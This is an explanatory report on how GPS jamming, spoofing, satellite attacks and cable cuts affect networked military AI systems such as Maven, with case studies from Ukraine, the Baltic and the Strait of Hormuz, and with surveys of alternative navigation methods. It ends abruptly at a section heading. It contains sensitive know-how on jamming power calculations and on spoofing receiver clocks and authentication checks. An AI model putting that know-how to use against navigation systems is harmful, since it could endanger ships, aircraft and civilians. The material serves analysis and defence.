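# AI systems under GPS denial, jamming, satellite attack and undersea cable cuts in near-peer conflict

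## What a networked AI system needs from satellites, radio links and cables

Military AI systems recognise objects in imagery, steer vehicles, combine reports from many sensors and suggest courses of action to commanders. Few work alone. A drone typically fixes its position from satellites, sends its video by radio, and relies on computers that may be on another continent for the harder analysis. In a near-peer conflict, a war between states of similar military strength, each side can attack the other's satellites, links and cables, and so cut off services that the system's designers assumed would be available.

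The US military already relies heavily on networked AI systems. One is Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran (Matt Mande and Gregory Allen, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, CSIS, 2026). Iran's forces interfered with satellite navigation on more than 1,000 commercial ships in a single day in March 2026 (Catherine Mignone, *Navigating Without GPS*, Belfer Center, 2026). China could do more than interfere with signals, since it has demonstrated missiles that destroy satellites in orbit.

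*AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) concludes that US forces should presume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. Firms that sell military AI supported that report. *When GPS Goes Dark* (Hamel, 2026) makes a similar argument about GPS, and Hamel discloses that he founded a company in the field. Even he acknowledges that radio control still works where interference is light, so how much a force loses will depend on where it is and who is nearby.

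### Terms

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS or China's BeiDou, provides signals that a receiver uses to find its position and the time. The receiver calculates its distance from several satellites using how long their signals took to arrive, and the same calculation gives it both its position and the exact time. Together with finding a route, these uses are called positioning, navigation and timing (PNT).

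The need for accurate timing is easy to overlook. Wireless telephone and data networks use GPS time to keep their base stations synchronized, according to the US government's *GPS and Business Efficiency*. In *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems*, the timing specialist Michael Lombardi warns that critical infrastructure often cannot function properly without accurate time signals. A force that loses GPS may therefore also lose some of its communications once its backup clocks have drifted far enough.

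A data link is the radio connection that carries commands, video and messages between a machine and others. Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one, and it works against both data links and satellite navigation. Spoofing sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real, so it computes the wrong position or time. Both are forms of electronic warfare, which includes the military use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or detect, and defence against that use.

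The US military calls bad connectivity DDIL, short for denied, degraded, intermittent or limited communications. Roughly, "denied" means nothing gets through, "degraded" means messages arrive slowly and with errors, "intermittent" means the connection comes and goes, and "limited" means it holds but carries little. The Atlantic Council's *AI and Edge Continuum Memo* (2023) uses "disrupted" instead of "degraded", and some writers drop a letter from the acronym. Chan, Santry and Hawkins, researchers and officials in the American and British defence establishments, count environmental and systemic causes as well as hostile ones.

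Inference is the running of a trained AI model on new data. Cloud inference happens in a distant data centre, and on-board inference happens on the machine itself. The balance has shifted quickly toward on-board inference. Krishnan and Ting describe the drone of 2014 as little more than a terminal that relied on its operator and a few hand-written flight routines, whereas a drone of 2026 can host a model that handles both images and language. Inference can also happen between the machine and the data centre. The Atlantic Council memo proposes four layers of computers, from the front line upward, for DDIL networks.

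### Degrees of control

Under remote control, a person flies or drives the machine throughout. Under supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, the machine can carry out its task without a person after launch.

The US Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. If its operator can step in and end an engagement, the autonomous weapon is also "operator-supervised". Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" (approving each engagement) or "on the loop" (able to veto). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons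 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) loosely matches these terms to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories.

A system's category depends on more than what its software can do. In the same article's example, the Altius drone from the American company Anduril could run a whole mission by itself, but its operators reportedly still make the final decision to strike.

A supervisor can stop a weapon only if the data link to it works. The US Department of Defense recognises this problem in its definition of "failure", which lists communications degradation, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive that contains this definition, so the wording may change.

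### One report, from drone to commander

Suppose a surveillance drone films a vehicle, and a commander some distance away has to decide what to do about it. The chain below is a composite of public descriptions of Maven and the American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed surveillance drone. A small quadcopter flown from a trench would have a much shorter chain.

The drone first has to reach the right area and stay there. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a ground crew near the airfield handles a Reaper's takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, while a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The drone therefore needs position data and a stream of commands from outside. Without satellite navigation, it has to use other means, in the worst case dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position and the movement measured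 since, with an error that keeps growing. If the commands stop, the drone follows its lost-link behaviour, which is programmed in advance for when it loses contact with its operator.

Next, a model has to detect the vehicle. According to CSIS, Maven's vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each on the user's screen. If the model runs on the drone, this step needs nothing from outside the drone while it runs. If the model runs elsewhere, the video has to reach it first. In round numbers, a compressed video stream might take 5 million bits per second, while a message giving the type of vehicle, its location and the time might take 1,600 bits. One second of video therefore uses as much data as about 3,000 such messages. A link too weak for the video may carry the message easily, but then nobody at the far end can check the model's detection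 against the picture.

The report also needs a place and a time. Software computes the vehicle's location from the drone's own position, the camera's direction and the distance to the ground. Any error in the drone's position carries over to the vehicle's. An error of one degree in the camera's direction, at a range of 10 kilometres, adds about 175 metres. On long surveillance flights without a reliable fix, according to the Belfer Center paper, imagery would be tied to an area too large to be of operational use. Spoofing is worse, because the report then gives precise coordinates for the wrong place. Clock errors similarly misplace anything that moves. A vehicle at 60 kilometres per hour covers 500 metres in half a minute, so two drones whose clocks differ by half a minute may report one vehicle as two.

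The drone then has to send its report to headquarters. At the Reaper's ceiling of 15,240 metres, the horizon is about 440 kilometres away, and a direct radio link reaches little further. Beyond that range, the signal goes through a satellite. If the satellite or the terminal fails, the drone is useless to its headquarters even if everything else on it works. Uncrewed US Navy boats were similarly left without control when they lost Starlink, a satellite internet service.

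Cables carry the traffic onward. For American strikes in Yemen, DW's *US drone war* (2025) describes a pilot in Florida whose commands travel by fibre-optic cable to the US air base at Ramstein in Germany, which relays them because the Earth's curvature rules out direct radio. ECCHR, the campaign group behind a German lawsuit over a 2012 strike, adds in *No responsibility, no consequences* that Ramstein houses the largest American data distribution and analysis centre outside the United States. The group had a legal interest in showing that the base was indispensable, and the routes may have changed since. Still, an arrangement like this puts the relay and the analysis in one place. If a cable fails, traffic has to crowd onto the remaining routes and may arrive late or not at all.

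In the data centre, larger models compare the report with data from other sources. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. This step needs electricity, working machines, a secure network and fresh data from all those sources. It also needs a model supplier, and a contract dispute can threaten access to the model without any enemy attack. In 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude had been the only language model in Maven, refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use". The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor"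 and that switching vendors on a classified network was slow.

Finally, the system returns its results as advice. In a Pentagon demonstration described by Al-Monitor (2026), Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available aircraft and weapons, and presented a commander with options. The comparison uses time to strike, distance and fuel, so the system needs position data for friendly aircraft, which also travels over links. A ranking based on positions from twenty minutes ago looks the same on the screen as one based on current positions.

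If the chain broke, a headquarters that had shrunk its staff to fit the software would have few people left to do the work by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The US Army describes Maven as automating tasks that staff used to perform on older command-post software.

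### Four kinds of failure

Very different attacks can cause the same problem for a commander, so it helps to sort failures by how they affect the information the user receives.

- No data: the report never arrives, because of a jammed link, a dead satellite or a cut cable.
- Late data: the report arrives after the world has changed. It has become stale information, correct when sent but perhaps no longer.
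- False data: the report arrives on time and is wrong, because of a spoofed position, a decoy or a mistaken model.
- No computing: the data are there, but the model that should process them is out of reach, destroyed, without power or withdrawn.

These failures differ in how easy they are to notice. A missing model usually produces an error message. Missing data are harder to spot, since a map with no enemy vehicles on it may mean that there are none or that the drones watching for them have stopped reporting. Late data are manageable as long as every report carries an accurate time tag and somebody checks it. False data can pass through the whole chain undetected, and a larger model downstream may make them seem more certain.

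The categories also overlap. A spoofed clock can make an old report look new. A receiver that rejects suspicious satellite signals replaces false data with no data, which is usually better, but the drone then needs another way to find its position.

### The trade-off between links and navigation

One remedy for fragile links is to let machines do more by themselves. The Belfer Center paper argues that as machines move from remote control towards full autonomy, they need less bandwidth, but their own navigation has to be more precise and update more often.

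A remote pilot with a live picture can compensate for a bad position fix by steering by visible landmarks, such as a road, a river or a burnt-out truck. Fibre-optic drones, common in Ukraine, trail a thin cable back to the operator, so radio jamming does not break the control link and the pilot can still steer by sight. But as Hamel points out, the cable limits range, adds weight, snags, can lead the enemy back to the operator, and fails with a single cut.

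A loitering munition flying for hours with no contact is at the other end. This kind of drone circles until it finds something to crash into. With no pilot to correct it, its navigation error builds up, and if it drifts too far, it misses or hits something nearby. The Belfer Center paper's example of such a weapon needs to be accurate to within a metre at the end of its flight. The drone also needs better perception, because nobody is checking whether the object on camera is a tank or a tractor.

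The paper states the trade-off as a general rule but offers no measurements for it. The rule is probably too simple, because good perception can substitute for good navigation. Some Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance, software that steers them over the last stretch to a target the operator has chosen. They can finish an attack after losing radio because they follow the camera image and have little need for coordinates. This helps only once the target is in view, so the drone must still navigate to within sight of it.

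A single machine can combine approaches from different points on the scale. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists upgrades to the aircraft that include anti-jam GPS, sturdier control links and more automatic flight, and the Air Force is also working on control through low-orbit satellites. A large aircraft has the room and budget for all of this, but a small drone's designers have to choose, because limits on size, weight and power rule out many of the sensors that could replace GPS. Even expensive programmes can neglect navigation without GPS. The Air Force's contracts for autonomy software on its new uncrewed fighters are criticised in the Belfer Center paper for specifying what the software should do but not how the aircraft would find its way if GPS were lost.

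## How satellite navigation is jammed and spoofed

Every navigation satellite keeps transmitting its own position and the time at which the signal left, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so the trip takes around 70 milliseconds. But light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, and the cheap clock inside a receiver is usually wrong by far more than that. The receiver gets around this by treating its own clock error as one more unknown. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, give the relation for each satellite, which in words is:

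measured range = true distance to the satellite + (speed of light × receiver clock error)

Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

By the time the signal reaches the ground, it has spread over so large an area that an antenna picks up only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, well below the radio noise inside the receiver. The receiver can still find the signal because each satellite repeats a known code. The receiver slides its own copy of the code along the incoming noise until it lines up with the satellite's code, so that the signal adds up and the noise mostly averages out. This method also gives some protection against interference, and an ordinary civilian receiver can tolerate noise perhaps a few thousand times stronger than the satellite signal.

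### The jamming-to-signal ratio

A low-power jammer can exceed that limit because it is much closer to the receiver than the satellites are. Engineers usually measure jamming by the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the power received from the jammer divided by the power received from the satellite. They express it in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

In a textbook case, a 1-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from a receiver, with simple antennas and nothing in between. The standard free-space formula, which *Chasing Lightning* (Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys, 2026) also uses, gives the signal loss from the distance and the wavelength, which is 0.19 metres for the main GPS signal.

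path loss = 20 log₁₀ (4π × 10,000 ÷ 0.19) ≈ 116 dB

The jammer transmits one watt, or 0 dBW (decibels relative to one watt). Its signal arrives at about −116 dBW, while the civilian GPS signal arrives at about −158 dBW. The 42 dB difference makes the jammer's signal roughly 16,000 times as strong, so most ordinary receivers would fail.

A receiver antenna that suppresses the jammer by 30 dB, a factor of 1,000, cuts the jammer's range by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, because power in free space falls with the square of distance. A jammer that worked out to 32 kilometres now works out to about one kilometre. The attacker can restore the original range by transmitting 1,000 watts instead of one. A truck can supply that much power, but a stronger transmitter is easier to find and hit.

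Real ranges are often shorter than this calculation suggests. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block the jamming signal, so a soldier behind a ridge may be unaffected while a drone overhead is in view of several jammers.

A transmitter in orbit can reach a much wider area than one on the ground, because the horizon blocks less of its signal. Clements and colleagues examined data from 165 ground stations and found 75 days since 2019 on which a strong burst of interference hit the main GPS frequency across a wide area of Europe, Greenland and Canada. They traced one burst, in February 2026, to the Russian early-warning satellite Cosmos 2546, and they think its sister satellites caused the others. US Air Force officials have confirmed the finding, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026). The bursts lasted less than ten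 seconds and did little harm. They fell mostly within business hours on working days, which suggests that people were triggering them but doesn't show why.

### False positions

A spoofer's signals must be strong enough for the receiver to track them instead of the real ones, and timed so that it calculates a false position or time. The civilian codes are public, so a spoofer can copy them. The receiver processes the false signals correctly, so the result may look normal.

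Suppose a spoofer shifts a drone's computed position 500 metres to the east. The autopilot corrects to the west, and once the computed position is back on the planned route, the drone is actually flying 500 metres west of it. If the camera then detects a vehicle, the software adds the camera's measurement to the false position and reports the vehicle 500 metres east of its true position. A drone that had simply lost its fix would have switched to a fallback, or at least marked its reports as unreliable.

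Spoofing can mislead a drone even if it has other sensors on board. In sensor fusion, software combines several uncertain measurements into one estimate, weighting each by how reliable it is. Satellite fixes normally get a lot of weight because they are usually the best measurement available, and a strong, clean counterfeit signal may look better than the real one. The software also uses satellite fixes to correct drift in the motion sensors, so a spoofer can make their readings wrong too, and the errors may last for a while after the false signal stops.

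A false position is worse than none only if it goes unnoticed. A captain whose chart shows the ship at an airport will notice the error. The dangerous errors are plausible ones in uncrewed machines, because nobody is on board to question them.

### False and missing time

A receiver calculates time from the same equations as position, so a spoofer can also shift its clock. Delaying every satellite's signal equally shifts the clock without changing the position, because the delay has the same effect on the equations as an error in the receiver's own clock. A check that monitors only position would not detect this.

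GPS sets ships' clocks and synchronizes their radar equipment, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). Ramsey Faragher, who heads Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, says in Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* that corrupted position or timing data can make secondary systems on board fail.

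Losing the satellite time signal causes problems more slowly, as backup clocks drift. A clock that gains one part in a billion is off by 3.6 microseconds after an hour and 86 after a day. Many mobile networks need neighbouring base stations to agree to within about 3 microseconds, so this clock would keep them synchronised for less than an hour. Better backup clocks stay accurate enough for much longer, but they cost more.

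### Ukraine and the Baltic

The Belfer Center paper cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments from 2024, since made public, which found that GPS disruption had degraded two American weapons. These were the Excalibur guided artillery shell and JDAM-Extended Range (JDAM-ER), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a glide weapon. The paper gives no hit rates, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

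Ukraine also uses spoofing. *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, 2026) describes two Russian ballistic missiles that were heading for a government site in Kyiv earlier that year and crashed into the Dnipro River. A Ukrainian unit called Night Watch says it brought them down with its Lima system. Around that time, navigation apps on many phones in Kyiv showed their users in Peru. The phone errors are good evidence that someone was transmitting false signals over the city, but much weaker evidence that the signals diverted the missiles, which could have missed for other reasons. Night Watch also has an interest in claiming the success.

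Interference in the Baltic has affected countries outside the war. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania accused Russia in May 2026 of using spoofing to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace. One drone hit a Latvian oil depot on 7 May and exploded, and a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia on 19 May. In Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), a Lithuanian official said Russia had gone from three spoofing antennas in its Kaliningrad exclave in early 2025 to 36, and that they reached up to 450 kilometres. He did not explain how anyone had measured that. Moscow has frequently denied such accusations.

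Russian interference seems quite likely to have thrown the drones off course, since it gets worse when Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. It is much harder to establish that Russia chose where they would end up. If Russia were only trying to protect its own refineries and ports, it would produce the same spikes in interference, and some of the deflected drones would come down in neighbouring states. Sending a drone to a particular depot would take far more control, and would probably require tracking the drone continuously in flight.

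Radio signals at GPS frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so a ground-level antenna can reach a receiver 450 kilometres away only if the receiver is about 12 kilometres up, around the height of an airliner. A drone flying at 100 metres would be below the horizon of even a 100-metre mast beyond roughly 80 kilometres. Estonia is about 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad at its nearest, so a low-flying drone that strayed there must have gone wrong earlier in its flight or been affected by a transmitter somewhere else.

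The interference also affects civilians near Kaliningrad. The same official told Reuters that mobile phone networks there had deteriorated because of interference on some of their frequencies. In the port of Klaipėda, online bus timetables, which track the buses by GPS, stop working during the spikes.

### Ships near the Strait of Hormuz

Soon after the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, ships in the Gulf began to appear in impossible places on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their positions to each other. The tracking company Windward monitors AIS for faulty broadcasts. Its *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East* reported that more than 1,100 vessels were affected within 24 hours, and that some appeared to be at an airport or a nuclear power plant. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during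 Epic Fury* also gives a figure of 1,100 vessels, but for the two months from 28 February to 30 April.

The one-day figure is correct. Windward made the count, and Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* also reported it as a single day's total. Windward's next count, in *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*, confirms this. It found more than 1,650 affected vessels on 7 March alone, 55% more than a week earlier, which puts the earlier daily figure at about 1,065. The Space Review took its number from a bulletin dated 30 April, so the two months may be the period the bulletin covered.

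Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, counts only cargo-carrying ships and gets lower numbers. It found 655 different ships and 1,735 incidents in the first few days. Its article *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* then reported 559 ships on 7 March. The article's total of 2,694 vessels for the first eight days is probably the sum of the daily counts, which would count a ship affected on five days five times.

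It is less clear who was responsible. The Belfer Center paper blames Iranian forces. Early in the war, Faragher thought the most likely source was Iran's neighbours, which had turned on their defences against Iranian drones. If so, many of these ships were affected by interference meant for drones. But he also suspected Iran of trying to deny use of the strait. "The entire region is full of noise from lots of sources," he told Lloyd's List.

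A ship's false position also affects the ships around it, because AIS broadcasts the error to them. A crew whose own fix is correct still sees nearby ships in the wrong places on its screen. An experienced crew might steer a single ship through by eye, but the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) notes that the problem multiplies when more than 100 untracked vessels are moving through a strait 21 miles wide at its narrowest. Drones that share their positions could have the same problem.

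The interference came and went over the following months. On 10 March the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advice to merchant ships, reported more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours. By 12 April JMIC was calling the interference "localized and sporadic", but on 24 September it still listed the interference as recurring. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that in November the interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

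### Receiver defences and their limits

The main defence against jamming is an adaptive antenna, an array of several small antennas side by side. A jammer's signal reaches each antenna at a slightly different time, and a processor combines their outputs so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out. This cancellation is the source of figures like the 30 dB in the example. An array can generally cancel one fewer jammer than it has antennas, so four antennas can cancel three jammers in different directions. The receiver also loses any satellite close to a cancelled direction.

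Size also limits the use of these arrays, because the elements usually sit about half a wavelength apart, nearly 10 centimetres for GPS, and each needs its own electronics. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, judge such arrays unsuitable for small drones. They also find that most small drones navigate only by GPS. Small drones are therefore especially exposed to jamming and poorly suited to carrying the best protection against it.

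The American armed forces have encrypted GPS signals whose codes depend on a secret key, so a spoofer without the key cannot generate a convincing copy. The spoofer could still record the real signal and play it back late, and a jammer doesn't need the key. American guided weapons such as Excalibur and JDAM are designed to use the encrypted signals, but the Ukrainian assessments found that interference still degraded them. The keys also need protection, which makes the signals awkward to use in cheap drones, because an enemy will regularly recover drones that come down. Allies without access to the keys can't use the encrypted signals.

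Europe's Galileo system lets civilian receivers check that navigation messages are genuine, through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The signal stays public, but each satellite adds a short tag computed with a key it has not yet released. The receiver stores the message and tag, then uses the key, once released, to check that they match. A forger would need the key before its release. To confirm that a new key is genuine, the receiver runs it through a one-way function and checks that the result is the previous key. Nobody can reverse the function to work out the next key.

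The scheme requires the receiver to know the time, typically to within 30 seconds. Otherwise, it could accept a message authenticated with an old key. Wang and colleagues got false signals past the check on four receivers, two of them commercial products, when the receiver's own reference clock was wrong. Authentication doesn't prevent jamming, and it covers only the message's contents. The receiver calculates its position from when the message arrives, so a delayed copy of a genuine signal remains a threat.

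Many receivers in service cannot use even the newer civilian signals. Todd Humphreys, one of the researchers behind *Chasing Lightning*, says that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, and that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use anything else. He calls that technology 15 years out of date.

Consistency checks are cheaper, since they compare the satellite fix with other information the machine has. Some are trivial, such as a speed limit. Defense Mirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* mentions a tanker that reported a speed of 102 knots, when ships of its type usually do about 16. Any software with a speed limit would have rejected that. But *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait, on tracks they never followed.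 A straight track at a plausible speed would pass the same test. Detecting it requires an independent measurement of motion or position, from inertial sensors or a camera for example, and those measurements also have errors. If the false position drifts away from the true one slowly enough, the disagreement can stay within the normal error for a long time.

Several drones flying together can also detect spoofing by comparing the signals they receive. A real satellite is so far away that its signal reaches all of them from practically the same direction. A spoofer on the ground is closer, which causes small differences between the drones' signals that can reveal it. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) calculates the range of this method for 16 drones spread over 90 metres, against an attacker who shifts the whole formation without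 distorting it. With the drones flying straight and ten seconds of data, the chance of detection fell below half once the transmitter was more than 3.4 to 5.6 kilometres away, depending on the time of day. A minute of data raised that limit to between 7.6 and 13.8 kilometres. Turning helped much more if the drones could also measure velocity ten times as finely, which raised the ten-second limit to between 27 and 43 kilometres. These distances come from calculations, not flights. They suggest the method works best against a small spoofer nearby, and less well against a powerful one far behind the front.

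## Finding position and time without satellites

A machine that ignores false or jammed satellite signals still needs another way to find its position. Most substitutes for satellite navigation pair an inertial system, which keeps a running estimate of position, with another measurement that occasionally corrects it. These corrections vary widely in accuracy, how often they are available, and what stops them from working.

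### Inertial drift

An inertial navigation system measures acceleration with accelerometers and rotation with gyroscopes. Software adds up the acceleration over time to get speed, and the speed to get distance travelled. Jamming doesn't affect this kind of dead reckoning, because it needs no outside signal. But the sensors' errors also add up, so the position estimate becomes less accurate over time.

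Suppose an accelerometer has a constant bias *b*, so that it always reads slightly too high. After a time *t*, the speed is wrong by *b* × *t*, and the position error is the running total of the speed error:

position error = ½ × b × t²

An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity is about 0.0098 metres per second squared. After one minute the position error is ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres. After ten minutes it is 100 times as large, about 1.8 kilometres.

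Gyroscope errors grow faster still. Accelerometers respond to gravity as well as to motion, so the software has to subtract gravity, and it relies on the gyroscopes to know which way is down. If a gyroscope has a constant bias *ω*, the estimated vertical tilts by an angle *ω* × *t*. A small part of gravity then looks like sideways acceleration, and adding that up twice gives an error that grows with the cube of time:

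position error = ⅙ × g × ω × t³

The gyroscope chips in a small drone could plausibly drift by 10 degrees an hour, which would cause a position error of about 17 metres after one minute and about 17 kilometres after ten.

Both formulas hold for roughly the first ten or twenty minutes. On longer trips, a wrong position makes the software subtract gravity in slightly the wrong direction, which pushes the estimate back toward the true position. The error from the accelerometers then oscillates with a period of about 84 minutes, while errors from the gyroscopes keep accumulating.

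Better sensors slow the drift. Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*, used an inertial system whose gyroscopes start with an error within 0.01 degrees an hour, a thousandth of the error in the example. Cheap drones can't carry sensors like that, so they need corrections within minutes.

### Cameras and terrain

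Visual odometry estimates a machine's motion from how features move between one camera image and the next. A single camera can't distinguish a small scene nearby from a large one far away, so the software usually takes the scale from the inertial sensors. The error grows mainly with distance flown. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) reports typical errors of 8 to 53 metres on competition flights of about a kilometre, even with a compass to correct the heading. The method fails in darkness or fog, over surfaces without texture, and under vibration. In simulation, one widely used mapping program could not track reliably at speeds above 2 metres per second.

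Matching camera images to a stored map gives a position, which removes the accumulated drift. According to the Belfer Center paper, the Tomahawk cruise missile was doing this in 1986, and modern versions are accurate to roughly six metres. Cloud or a change in lighting or season can prevent a match. Shelling presumably can too, if the stored images predate it. The method also works poorly close to the ground, where a drone's camera captures walls and tree trunks but the satellite image shows roofs and treetops.

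Terrain matching uses the shape of the ground instead. A radar or laser altimeter measures height above the ground along the route, and software looks for the same profile in an elevation map. The Belfer Center paper assumes a typical error of 28 metres. Radar works in the dark and through cloud, but flat land and open water have no profile to match. An altimeter also has to transmit, which may help an enemy find the aircraft.

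An enemy can also attack these sensors directly. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists methods including visual patterns that fool image recognition and false echoes sent to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

### Magnetic maps

The Earth's core produces a magnetic field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. Rocks in the crust add local variations, typically 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, that are stable enough to map. An aircraft can record these variations along its route and look for the best-fitting track on the map. This works at night and in cloud. It is very hard to jam from a distance because a magnet's field falls off with the cube of distance.

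In magnetic navigation, the aircraft's metal and electrical currents can produce interference 100 to 1,000 times larger than the variations used to find position, so the software has to learn the aircraft's own field and subtract it. The Earth's field also shifts by about 100 nanotesla over a day, and by thousands during a strong solar storm. Public global maps are another limit, since they resolve only about 3 kilometres and have large gaps over the oceans.

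Muradoğlu and colleagues, who all work for the Australian company Q-CTRL, flew a magnetic navigation system more than 6,700 kilometres in a small Cessna in February 2025. Their best result was an error of 22 metres after 365 kilometres, but on that flight the system also received the aircraft's three-dimensional velocity. They describe only the flights that used an ordinary airspeed sensor as complete satellite denial. On one of those flights, the error after 365 kilometres was 515 metres, compared with 19.3 kilometres for the inertial system. At 15,000 to 19,000 feet, where the magnetic variations are fainter, the magnetic system was off by about 2 kilometres.

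The 19.3-kilometre baseline error probably makes the improvement look too large. According to its specifications, the inertial system should have drifted by a few kilometres at most during a flight of that length. Much of the remaining error may have come from the airspeed sensor, which can't measure how far the wind carries the aircraft. The 515-metre error is therefore more informative than the reported 38-fold improvement.

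Results from other companies are similar. SandboxAQ tested its AQNav system across the United States with Acubed, an Airbus subsidiary. According to SandboxAQ figures reported by GPS World, the system's position estimate was within 550 metres of the aircraft's true position for 64% of the flight time and within 1,852 metres, or one nautical mile, for 95%. The best flight, over mountains and forest in California, had an error of under 74 metres, according to Geo Week News' *SandboxAQ and Acubed Release Commercial AI Navigation Prototype and MagNav Test Results*. Joint Base Charleston reported that in an earlier demonstration on a C-17, a large military transport, the same system's error stayed within a nautical mile on three of five segments.

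The most recent large test is harder to interpret. In June 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and Honeywell flew a magnetic system on an Embraer 170 jet between Seattle's Puget Sound and southern Alaska. After 4 hours and 23 minutes over the ocean without GPS, the system had improved position accuracy by 89% over traditional backup methods, according to a DIU statement quoted in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* (Harper, 2026). The statement does not give the error as a distance. An 89% improvement would leave an error of 1.1 kilometres if the backup was off by 10 kilometres, or 5.5 if it was off by 50. Airforce Technology says the backup methods include radar mapping and visual cues, which have few features to detect over open sea.

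All these aircraft had people on board and plenty of room. The first reported test on a drone cheap enough to lose came in the summer of 2026, when Northrop Grumman flew AQNav on its Lumberjack (D'Urso, 2026, *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*). The companies paired it with visual navigation, which makes sense because an error of 500 metres is far too large for hitting a target but small enough to bring a drone to the area where its camera can take over.

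### Stars and other radio signals

A star tracker photographs the sky and compares it with a catalogue. If the machine also knows the time and which way is down, it can calculate its position from the angles of the stars. An angular error of one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, moves the position by one nautical mile, and an error of one arcsecond moves it by about 31 metres. Knowing which way is down to within an arcsecond is difficult on a moving aircraft, so the position is often much less accurate than the camera alone would allow. The stars also show the machine's orientation, which limits the gyroscope error. Clouds above the machine block its view, and daylight hides most stars from ordinary cameras. Some new trackers work by day, and Boeing's *Beyond GPS* (2025) describes flights with one.

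Machines can also use signals of opportunity, which are radio signals meant for something else, such as those from mobile phone masts or television transmitters. If the transmitters' locations are known, a receiver can estimate its distance from several of them to find its position, much as it does with satellites. These signals are plentiful in cities, but an enemy can jam them, and a major war would probably destroy many of the transmitters or cut their power.

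Companies such as Xona and TrustPoint propose dedicated navigation satellites in low orbit, and some Starlink terminals can already locate themselves without GPS. With the same transmitter and antenna, a signal from 1,000 kilometres up arrives about 400 times stronger than one from a GPS satellite at 20,200 kilometres. A jammer on the ground would have to be about 20 times closer to have the same effect. But each low satellite covers a smaller area, so a constellation needs many more of them. As the Belfer Center paper points out, these satellites are exposed to the same anti-satellite weapons as GPS, so a force expecting attacks in orbit would still need another source of position and time.

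### Quantum sensors and gravity

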